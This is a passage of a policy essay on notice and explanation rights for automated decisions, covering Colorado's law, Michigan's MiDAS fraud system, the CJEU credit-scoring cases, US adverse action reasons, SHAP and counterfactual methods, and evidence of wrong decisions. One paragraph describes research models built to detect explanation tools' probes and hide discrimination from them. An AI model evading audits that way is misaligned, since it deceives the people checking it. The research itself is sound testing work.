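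Enforcement may be the weak point. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the duties, and until 2030 a deployer will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. Someone who never receives a notice is unlikely to report its absence. The attorney general issued draft rules on 6 October and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber wanted at least a year's delay after the final rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also postpone the start, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as 1 January.

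From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and most larger organisations will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially contribute to, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. They will not have to contact anyone when they make a decision.

| Rule | Who gives notice | When | A decision was made | Software was involved | It can be challenged |
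|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Deployer | At collection of the data, or within a month | No | If solely automated | Not expressly |
| GDPR Article 15 | Deployer | On request | Not expressly | If solely automated | Not expressly |
| US adverse action notice | Lender | Usually within 30 days | Yes | No | Only data in a credit report |
| US due process | Public authority | Before the loss | Yes | No | Yes |
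| Medical device law | Usually nobody | – | No | No | No |
| AI Act Article 26(11) | Deployer | No fixed moment; from 2 December 2027 | No | Yes | Not expressly |
| California privacy regulations | Larger businesses | By collection of the data; from 1 January 2027 | On request | If no meaningful human role | Right to opt out, with exceptions |
| California SB 947 | Employer | On dismissal or discipline | Yes | If primarily relied on | Human contact only |
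| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer | Before use and within 30 days of an adverse outcome; from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australian privacy policies | Agencies and larger organisations | In advance; from 10 December 2026 | No | Yes | No |

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

A duty to give notice achieves little if the notice goes to an abandoned account or omits what the reader needs to know. Both happened in Michigan, where the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency used it to look for fraud by people who were receiving unemployment benefits or had received them in the previous six years. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), after both sides had gathered evidence, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means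 a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, fixed sequences of rules that the agency had drawn up.

When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to reply, and others had 14. If claimants missed the deadline, the agency treated them as having deceived it on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had denied intending any. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) reproduces the options, which included "I needed the money". A consulting firm had advised the agency to make clear that the form concerned fraud and to show how much money was at stake. The agency's new form did neither, and it dropped the earlier form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

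MiDAS then issued each claimant two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and a bill for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not include the fact that they could appeal later for good cause, and many people learned of the finding only after the deadline. If claimants did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

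Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire in her online account in May 2014, and a year later demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She discovered the full sum when she checked her credit report. The agency had also sent her email alerts, but she admitted deleting some because she was no longer seeking benefits. Letters to another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, went to an old address, which she accepted she should have updated. The agency collected almost $6,000 from her. When it reconsidered her case in 2016, its letter to her also came back as undeliverable.

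The state's auditor general reported in April 2016 that the agency repeatedly sent notices to addresses from which earlier letters had been returned, and the agency agreed, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (2016). *Jones v. Flowers* dealt with much the same problem ten years earlier. Even a notice that arrived could be too vague to answer. A judge threw out the agency's demand that Daniel Di Gregorio, a crane operator, pay $33,000, because the agency had not specified what it accused him of doing. Weeks later he received another demand, for $6,000.

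Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Appeals had resolved 4,955 of them, or about 7 percent. In the other 62,784, claimants had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of these by itself, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those findings. It reversed 44 percent of the remaining 22,589, which the computer had referred to an investigator. Poor notice may not fully explain why so few people appealed, since some who got the letters may have lacked the money or confidence to do so, but the auditor's findings suggest that it explains a good part.

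A higher error rate, 93 percent, comes from an earlier stage, when, according to Bridge Michigan, the agency had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 computer decisions and confirmed fraud in 1,462. The Sixth Circuit credited the 93 percent figure to the auditor general, but the Associated Press (2017) traces it to a state review requested by Congressman Sander Levin. The figure does not mean that 93 percent of these people were entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the later reversals claimants had been overpaid without intending fraud. They were wrongly penalised, and a questionnaire that explained the discrepancy might have shown at the start that they had not intended fraud.

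The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action (State of Michigan, 2022). Only people whose money the state first collected on or after 9 March 2015 could share in the settlement, because the state's Supreme Court had ruled that earlier claims were too late. Someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 was therefore excluded, even if the state had notified them poorly.

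In the federal case, the courts did not finally decide whether the notices were constitutional. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit assumed the claimants' allegations were true and let the due process claim proceed. When the court decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* in 2023, the evidence showed that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices months or years before it took any money. The court held that two supervisors were immune. Whether the notices had reached people was no longer at issue in that appeal.

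Most of the newer duties might not have covered MiDAS. The AI Act's definition probably excludes a system that only follows rules written by people. Colorado exempts technology for fraud prevention, and California's privacy regulations apply to businesses, not state agencies. The older GDPR articles would have fitted better because they cover automated processing of any kind.

### Whether deployers send notices and people read them

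Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs did not replace human judgement enough to be covered. An applicant cannot tell which explanation applies, so she cannot conclude from a missing notice that no automated tool was used.

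A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that the city regulator also had trouble identifying non-compliance. The regulator had examined 32 companies and found one case. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A notice in a privacy policy only works if people read it, and most do not. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Almost three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour, and 98 percent of participants missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. Mortgage applicants may well read more carefully than students joining a free website, because they have more at stake. Still, Australia's disclosures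 will appear in privacy policies, as European ones usually do.

Letters do better, and their design matters. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) reports an experiment, run with the US tax authority, on about 35,000 people who had failed to claim a tax credit despite an earlier reminder. After another letter much like the first, 14 percent claimed. A simpler version with a clearer layout raised this to 23 percent. The same redesign might have had a different effect in Michigan, because these people stood to gain money by replying, whereas a letter about fraud may frighten people into putting it aside. But even with a clear letter offering money, most people did not respond. A rule that treats silence as an admission will therefore penalize many people who did nothing wrong.

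### Harms without an event

All these duties start from something that happens to a person, such as a refusal, a dismissal or the collection of her data, but a person can also be harmed when something does not happen, such as when she is not shown a job advert. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski, Bogen and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook and specified the same audience for each. Facebook's software showed the adverts for timber jobs to an audience that was 90 percent male and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85 percent female. A woman who would have liked a timber job but was not shown the advert had made no application that could be refused, and could not see that she had lost anything.

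Notifying individuals does not work well for advertising. Almost no one on the platform sees any given advert, mostly for innocent reasons, so a message to everyone who missed it would be useless. Colorado's law reflects this by excluding advertising. A general disclosure would tell the woman that software selects the audience, but not that she had missed anything. The researchers found the pattern only because they could compare audiences, which no single user can do.

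A missed tumour is different because it affects a particular patient, who eventually falls ill. If software marks a scan as clear and the radiologist agrees, the patient gets a letter with good news and has no reason to question it. If she falls ill a year later, she may assume the cancer is new. Telling her beforehand that the hospital uses AI, as Texas requires, would not reveal the error, but it might prompt her to ask about it after the diagnosis.

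A later diagnosis could trigger a notice to the patient. English breast screening services already review the earlier mammograms of women whose cancer appears between screening appointments, and offer to tell them the results. A hospital could do the same for scans that software has read, if it has kept the software's original output and a record of which version produced it.

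## What an explanation of the decision must contain

Someone who knows that a decision went against her may still not know why. A deployer could explain it by describing the model in general, listing the data it used about her, naming the factors that counted most, or telling her what would have changed the result. These explanations serve different purposes, and legislators have mostly left courts and regulators to decide which ones she can demand. The leading European case arose from a phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

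### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because her credit standing was too low in an automated assessment by a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires. The agency went to court, arguing that anything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret.

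As the CJEU recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency gave CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to that information, her credit standing was very good, but the refusal had been based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. Austria's Federal Administrative Court held in October 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. That ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, thought the agency had already done enough, although the agency had given her no further information. CK therefore had to sue again to have the ruling enforced.

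The Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could have compared other people's scores with her own to check whether the agency was describing its real method.

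On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" matters because the agency had described a calculation that did not fit the refusal. If the agency had made two assessments, CK could see the one that went to the phone operator and learn how the agency had arrived at it.

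The court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex to explain. The court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

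This standard is better for understanding a decision than for checking it. A formula would mean little to most phone customers, but a specialist acting for CK could have run her data through it, and the Vienna court thought the agency's account could not be verified without at least the expert's list. The CJEU left the accuracy of the input data to the general right of access in Article 15, so a careful applicant should ask for her data as well as the explanation. The CJEU's suggested example is also more useful for recourse than for checking. A customer who learns that a longer stay at her address would have changed the result knows how to pass next time, but not whether her address was a sound basis for refusing her.

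### Who weighs the trade secret

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the affected person may see.

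The arrangement still depends on somebody starting a dispute. A company can refuse everyone at first and show its method to an authority only when a customer complains, and the authority needs staff who can understand it. This may also take years, as in CK's case, where more than five years passed between the first court's finding that the agency had infringed her rights and the CJEU's explanation of what the agency owed her.

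OQ, the applicant in the SCHUFA case, applied for a 5,000-euro loan in July 2018. She had no negative payment entries, but SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 percent, which the lender classed as a significantly increased to high risk. Her case went back to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025 that SCHUFA's general description of its scoring was inadequate. *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that SCHUFA has to identify the data it used, rank the factors by influence, explain why they predict repayment, and describe how changes in them would have altered the score. SCHUFA can keep its formula and comparison groups secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner must now make SCHUFA comply, but may choose how.

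The ranking makes this more demanding than the CJEU's own example. SCHUFA had also weakened its case for secrecy by announcing a simpler score in April 2025. The new score uses 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and consumers can add up the points by hand. This removes much of the problem, but the choice of criteria can still be unfair.

Other courts have disagreed about how far the right extends. The regional court in Bayreuth held that an agency must explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets did not excuse it from doing so. The court also accepted that a feeling of powerlessness can justify damages (LG Bayreuth, 2025). Weeks earlier, a regional court in Munich had refused a similar request because it saw no Article 22 decision, and it had also accepted the trade secret claim (LG München II, 2025). A court can therefore still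 refuse an applicant an explanation if it finds that the score was not a decision under Article 22.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on 11 June 2026 that general economic parameters in a scoring model are not personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. A person can therefore use the general right of access to see that an agency has her age and postcode, but not to obtain the general statistics it combines with them. The court left open whether she can get the statistics under Article 15(1)(h).

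### The principal reasons for a credit refusal

When an American lender gives reasons for refusing credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to be specific. The lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, according to *§ 1002.9 Notifications* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation.

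Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if their connection to creditworthiness is not obvious. "Age of automobile" is an acceptable reason if the car's age was a factor. Lenders may give any number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. If an applicant passed an automated score and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

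Under the rule, an American applicant in CK's position learns less than the CJEU would require, but she learns it sooner. If the reason given is "length of residence", she can check that one fact, but she cannot tell whether three years at an address would have been enough or whether the model counted a long stay against applicants.

The bureau tried to adapt the rule to machine learning in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they could not escape the duty because a model was "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new", as quoted in CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022). In Circular 2023-03, it warned them against ticking the nearest box on its sample form when that box did not describe the real reason. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) explains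 that "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason if a lender had marked someone down for where she shopped. The lender would have to name the type of business, its location or the goods.

Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025 through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The law firm Krieg DeVault lists circular 2022-03 among them, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists 2023-03. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal is not necessarily final, but the bureau should not rely on the documents in the meantime. Consumers' lawyers may still be able to use the documents' reasoning in court, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how to do so (NCLC, 2025).

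A trade article, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), has since reported a "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject, but no circular with that number readily turns up on the bureau's site. The number is probably a mistake for 2022-03, which differs by one digit, so the article is poor evidence that the bureau has replaced what it withdrew.

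Most of a lender's duties survive the withdrawal. The statute has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot identify its specific reasons cannot lawfully complete the notice. The ban on misleading checklist reasons also follows from the commentary. Congress backed the commentary by protecting lenders who follow it in good faith from civil liability. The bureau amended the commentary in July 2026, but it still covers all methods of credit evaluation, including credit scoring. The demand for fine detail is less secure. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) objected that no reason on the bureau's own model forms was as specific as the location of a shop, and a lender could now make that argument with more confidence.

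### One refusal with two main reasons

A refusal based on even a simple scorecard can have more than one truthful explanation. The invented scorecard below gives an applicant more points for using less of her available credit, for having a longer credit history, and for having fewer recent enquiries from other lenders. She scores 85, and the pass mark is 108.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
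|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of history | 35 | 48 | 13 | 50 | 15 |
| Recent enquiries | 30 | 32 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| Total | 85 | 110 | 25 | 131 | 46 |

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, in which case her largest shortfall is in length of history. Or it may compare her with all applicants, in which case her largest shortfall is in credit use. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. It does not have to tell her which comparison it made.

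Her next step depends on which reason the lender gives. If the reason is her short credit history, she can do little except wait or check the date of her first account. If it is her credit use, she may pay off a card, or notice that the lender has counted a balance she cleared months ago. In this example, a notice with two reasons would include both factors whichever comparison group the lender used. But if the model had 50 factors and the notice listed only four, the choice of comparison group could determine whether a factor appears.

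### Reasons from public authorities

Public authorities often have to give fuller reasons, because a court may have to judge whether they acted lawfully. In the English planning case *South Buckinghamshire v Porter* (2004), the House of Lords held that reasons may be brief but must let the reader understand why the authority made its decision and what it concluded on the main disputed issues. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and fairness require them for many decisions. In the United States, *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires the official who decides a welfare hearing to state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence relied on.

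Software makes it easy for an authority to report a result as if it were a reason. Idaho changed how it calculated care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, then cut the budgets and sent notices that did not properly explain the cuts. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court kept in place an order protecting the budgets while the case continued. A person who reads only that her assessed need has fallen cannot tell whether her condition, an assessor's answer or the formula has changed.

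French law is more specific. On request, an authority that used an algorithm in an individual decision must disclose how and to what extent the algorithm contributed, the data used and their sources, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations carried out. The authority may still withhold legally protected secrets. These requirements are close to the Vienna expert's list. They work much better for a housing or benefit formula, in which officials chose each weight and can defend it, than for a neural network, whose millions of weights have no individual meaning.

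American courts also generally uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time, a principle from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). If an agency runs separate software months later to find out why its model rejected a claimant, the output looks more like a reconstruction than the grounds for the decision. The agency would be safer producing the explanation with the decision and keeping both.

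### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision was not solely automated. A person can demand the explanation from a deployer that based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

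An applicant whose bank has an employee look at each score before refusing could use Article 86 against the bank itself, even if Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. But Article 86 requires only the "main elements", which is less than the procedure and principles actually applied, and a bank may know little about how an outside firm's model works. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A patient whose scan the software misread has no right to an explanation under Article 86 or through a complaint about the device.

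It is unclear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposed delay as one to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so one could argue that the right already applies. But Chapter III also contains the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, and the right may not cover any of them until that rule is in force. For now, an applicant who can rely on the GDPR would be safer doing so.

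### How software produces an explanation

The reasons for a scorecard's decision can be read from its points. For a complex model, deployers often use a second program to estimate which features mattered. One such method, feature attribution, divides the difference between the applicant's result and a reference result among her features. Lundberg and Lee introduced a widely used version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It draws on the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing a team's gains among its members.

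The calculation starts with a comparison group. The program fixes some of the applicant's features at their real values, fills in the rest from the comparison group, and records the model's average output. It then fixes one more feature and records the change. Because the change depends on which features came earlier, the program averages over every possible order. For a model with *n* features, the amount assigned to feature *i* is

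φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the average output with only the features in S fixed. Real programs use shortcuts, since 50 features already have more than a quadrillion such sets.

Because points on the invented scorecard add up, the formula reduces to the applicant's points minus the comparison group's average. It gives −25, −15 and −6 when the comparison group is all applicants, and −10, −13 and −2 when it is those near the pass mark. The more advanced method therefore reproduces the disagreement between the two accepted methods, because somebody still has to choose the comparison group.

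Attributions can also mislead when features interact. Suppose a model subtracts 20 points only from people who have both high credit use and a short history, and the comparison group has neither. SHAP assigns 10 points of the loss to each feature, but correcting an error in either one would restore all 20. An applicant who read the attributions as the value of a correction would underestimate what she could gain by complaining.

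Attribution programs can also disagree about the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that common methods often did, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but detected the artificial data that explanation programs feed in and did not discriminate on it, so the explanations hid the discrimination. A deployer would have to do this deliberately, but the experiment shows why a deployer's explanation cannot by itself establish which procedure the deployer applied.

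A counterfactual explanation states what different input would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because it can inform people without disclosing the model. The program searches for altered data *x′* that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f(x′)* is the model's output on the altered data *x′*, and *y′* is the output she wanted. The first term penalises altered data that don't produce the output she wanted, and the second penalises differences between the altered data and her real data. The weight *λ* sets how closely the model's output must match the one she wanted.

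The applicant on the invented scorecard needs 23 more points. She could get them by raising her credit use score from 20 to 43, or by raising it to 30 and her length of history score from 35 to 48. Which change the program suggests depends on how the measure of distance *d* counts a change in each factor. If the deployer treats history as hard to change, the program will suggest credit use alone. That is reasonable advice on recourse, but it may hide a mistake in the recorded length of her history.

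Counterfactuals can still expose an error when they include the figure the deployer used. Suppose a bank tells an applicant who earns 35,000 euros, "You would have got the loan with an income of 30,000 euros; we recorded 20,000." She can check the recorded figure against her actual income, and she knows what to send the bank. Without that figure, she might only suspect a mistake. Whether an explanation can prove that a decision was wrong is a harder question.

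### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

Experiments provide little evidence that more explanation automatically helps people find more errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model, and showed only some of them how it calculated its predictions. Those people were better at predicting what a simple model would do, but worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake the model made on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that they had been overloaded with information.

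Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported a related problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Their participants judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. This is worrying for any bank that relies on staff to catch errors, because a plausible list of factors may reassure a reviewer who should be checking the file.

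Whether explanations reduce blind acceptance of an AI's answers depends on how much work they take to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. People can easily check a path drawn on a maze by following it to see if it hits a wall. A customer can't check "Credit use: −25" as easily unless the notice also includes the balance and limit behind it.

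All these participants were using a model's advice about something other than themselves. People who have lost something because of a decision may read an explanation more closely, and they know facts about themselves that a reviewer does not. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports an experiment with people closer to that position, 103 students on an online course whose essay grades an algorithm had adjusted. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. When they also saw the original grades and the adjustment, the gain in trust disappeared. The extra detail would not help a company that wants satisfied customers, but it may help a student with a real grievance, who would need the original grades to challenge the adjustment.

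Trust is a poor measure of an explanation. In a small experiment, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues found that explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). A deployer that tests its notices by asking customers whether they are satisfied with them could choose wording that discourages justified complaints. It would learn more by putting errors in test cases and counting how many people find them.

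People can find errors when they see the underlying data and have help. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2013, 1,001 consumers went through their credit reports with an assistant. About a quarter identified a possible error that could affect their credit score, and about a fifth of all participants had a report corrected after they disputed it. Most people don't have an assistant and would do less well. But the participants could also check the listed accounts and payments against what they remembered, which an applicant who is given only a ranking of factors cannot do.

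## What evidence shows that a decision was wrong

An applicant who knows why a bank refused her and which figures it used still has to show that the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual kinds of explanation are too weak to overturn a decision, though researchers often present explanations as the evidence of a mistake. They propose three other kinds of evidence that can be strong enough.

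### Wrong about the person or wrong about the data

Deployers want to know things they cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a student cheated. If a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, the decision is wrong by the bank's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision normatively incorrect.

The bank cannot know who will repay, so it relies on data and accepts some mistakes. It might lend only when more than 80 percent of people with the applicant's data would repay. If the true figure for people like her is 75 percent, refusing her follows the bank's policy, although she would probably have repaid. If the true figure is 85 percent but the model estimates 75, the refusal is based on a wrong estimate. The researchers call such a refusal epistemically incorrect, even if she would have defaulted.

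In symbols, *y* is 1 if the loan applicant would repay, *p(x)* is the true probability of repayment for people with her data *x*, and *τ* is the bank's threshold. The bank has only its model's estimate, *p̂*, and the data in its file, *x̃*, which may contain errors.

- Approval is right about the person if y = 1.
- Approval is right on the data if p(x) > τ.
- The bank actually approves if p̂(x̃) > τ.

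The last premise is that a bank committed to its own aims and threshold should reverse a refusal when someone shows that the refusal was wrong in either sense. This lets the applicant argue her case without persuading the bank that its policy is unfair, but gives her no way to object to the threshold itself.

### Why explanations show only an error nearby

People often hope to find mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a decision tree, a model made of branching yes-or-no questions, trained on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not help anyone get a loan, and applications this similar should get the same answer.

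So the model has made a mistake, but the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal. To overturn the refusal, the applicant would also have to show that the approval was right, and the counterfactual does not establish that.

The researchers prove the point with a simple example. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true probability of repaying, and the bank aims to lend only to applicants above 0.5. But the bank's model doubles every score below 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while an applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and wrongly receives a loan. The first applicant could rightly complain that the bank treats similar people differently, but the bank was still correct to refuse her.

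LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to a person's data, records the model's outputs and fits a simple formula to them, with a weight for each feature. For the German applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made repayment more likely. A weight in the wrong direction can show that the model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere near her case. But estimates can be inaccurate without putting anyone on the wrong side of the threshold.

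Anchors are rules that hold a model's result steady while the rest of the data vary. For example, a simpler decision tree refused all 83 past applicants who had certain kinds of current account and wanted more than 31 months to repay. If a particular savings record is sufficient reason to lend even over a long term, the tree is wrong about applicants in this group who have that record. This doesn't help a refused applicant without those savings, and an applicant who has them can argue that her refusal was wrong without citing an anchor. Rules that make one strength sufficient for a loan are rare in lending, because large debts can outweigh almost any strength.

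This reasoning relies on common sense that is often wrong. A bank may properly treat applicants of 17 and 18 differently, for example, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment. The German tree was also a poor model, right about 68 percent of test applicants when approving everybody would have been right about 70 percent. So oddities were probably easier to find in it than in a model that a bank had tested properly. The reasoning still applies to better models, because nearly every model is wrong about somebody.

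### Three kinds of stronger evidence

The three alternatives are disagreement among equally good models, incorrect data, and facts that the model never considered. A single invented case makes them easier to compare. A bank requires applicants to have at least an 80 percent estimated chance of repaying, and it refuses an applicant called Lena because its model estimates hers at 74 percent.

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about one person among models that perform equally well overall. It arises because the data do not settle every choice in building a model, such as its type, its settings or the random numbers that start its training. If the bank made those choices again 100 times, it would get 100 models of about the same accuracy. Say that 66 of them refuse Lena and 34 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues take the smaller share as their estimate:

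θ̂ = min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.34, 0.66) = 0.34

Of the 100 models, 66 refuse Lena and 34 approve her. Either approval or refusal is correct on her data, so at least 34 of the models are wrong about her. If the bank in effect picked its own model at random from this set, it had at least a 34 percent chance of picking one that is wrong about her.

The estimate of 0.34 is the share of models in the minority, not the chance that Lena's refusal was wrong. It would be the same if 66 models had approved her and 34 had refused, but she would then have a much better complaint. As it is, the bank can reply that two thirds of its models support the refusal. Lena therefore needs to know how many models approved her and how many refused. Even a unanimous refusal would not prove the bank right, since all 100 models could have learned the same mistake from the same data. The estimate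 is also too low on average when the set of models is small. If models would split evenly in the long run, a set of only two gives an average estimate of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because the two agree half the time.

It also matters why the models disagree. If their estimates all lie close to 80 percent, Lena is a borderline applicant, and approving everyone like her would lower the bank's threshold. If the estimates range from 40 to 95 percent, the bank knows little about people like her and has more to learn from a closer look.

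Incorrect data can give Lena a much stronger case. She finds that her file includes a court judgment against another woman of the same name for an unpaid debt. With the judgment removed, the bank's model puts Lena's chance of repaying at 83 percent, and the bank should approve her. It can hardly refuse without casting doubt on its model. If the correction had raised the estimate only to 78 percent, the refusal would have stood despite the error. She therefore has to see her data and find out what the model estimates from the corrected version.

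If the judgment really was Lena's, the estimate stays at 74 percent. But she has signed a contract for a permanent job at twice her present pay, and the application form asked only about current income. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the decision. In a cheating case, such evidence might be a student's drafts and handwritten notes. This kind of evidence comes closest to showing that the bank misjudged the person, because it goes beyond the data the model was built to use. It is also the hardest to assess, because the model has no field for a future salary. Lena has to persuade a member of staff that people with her record and her new contract repay more than 80 percent of the time.

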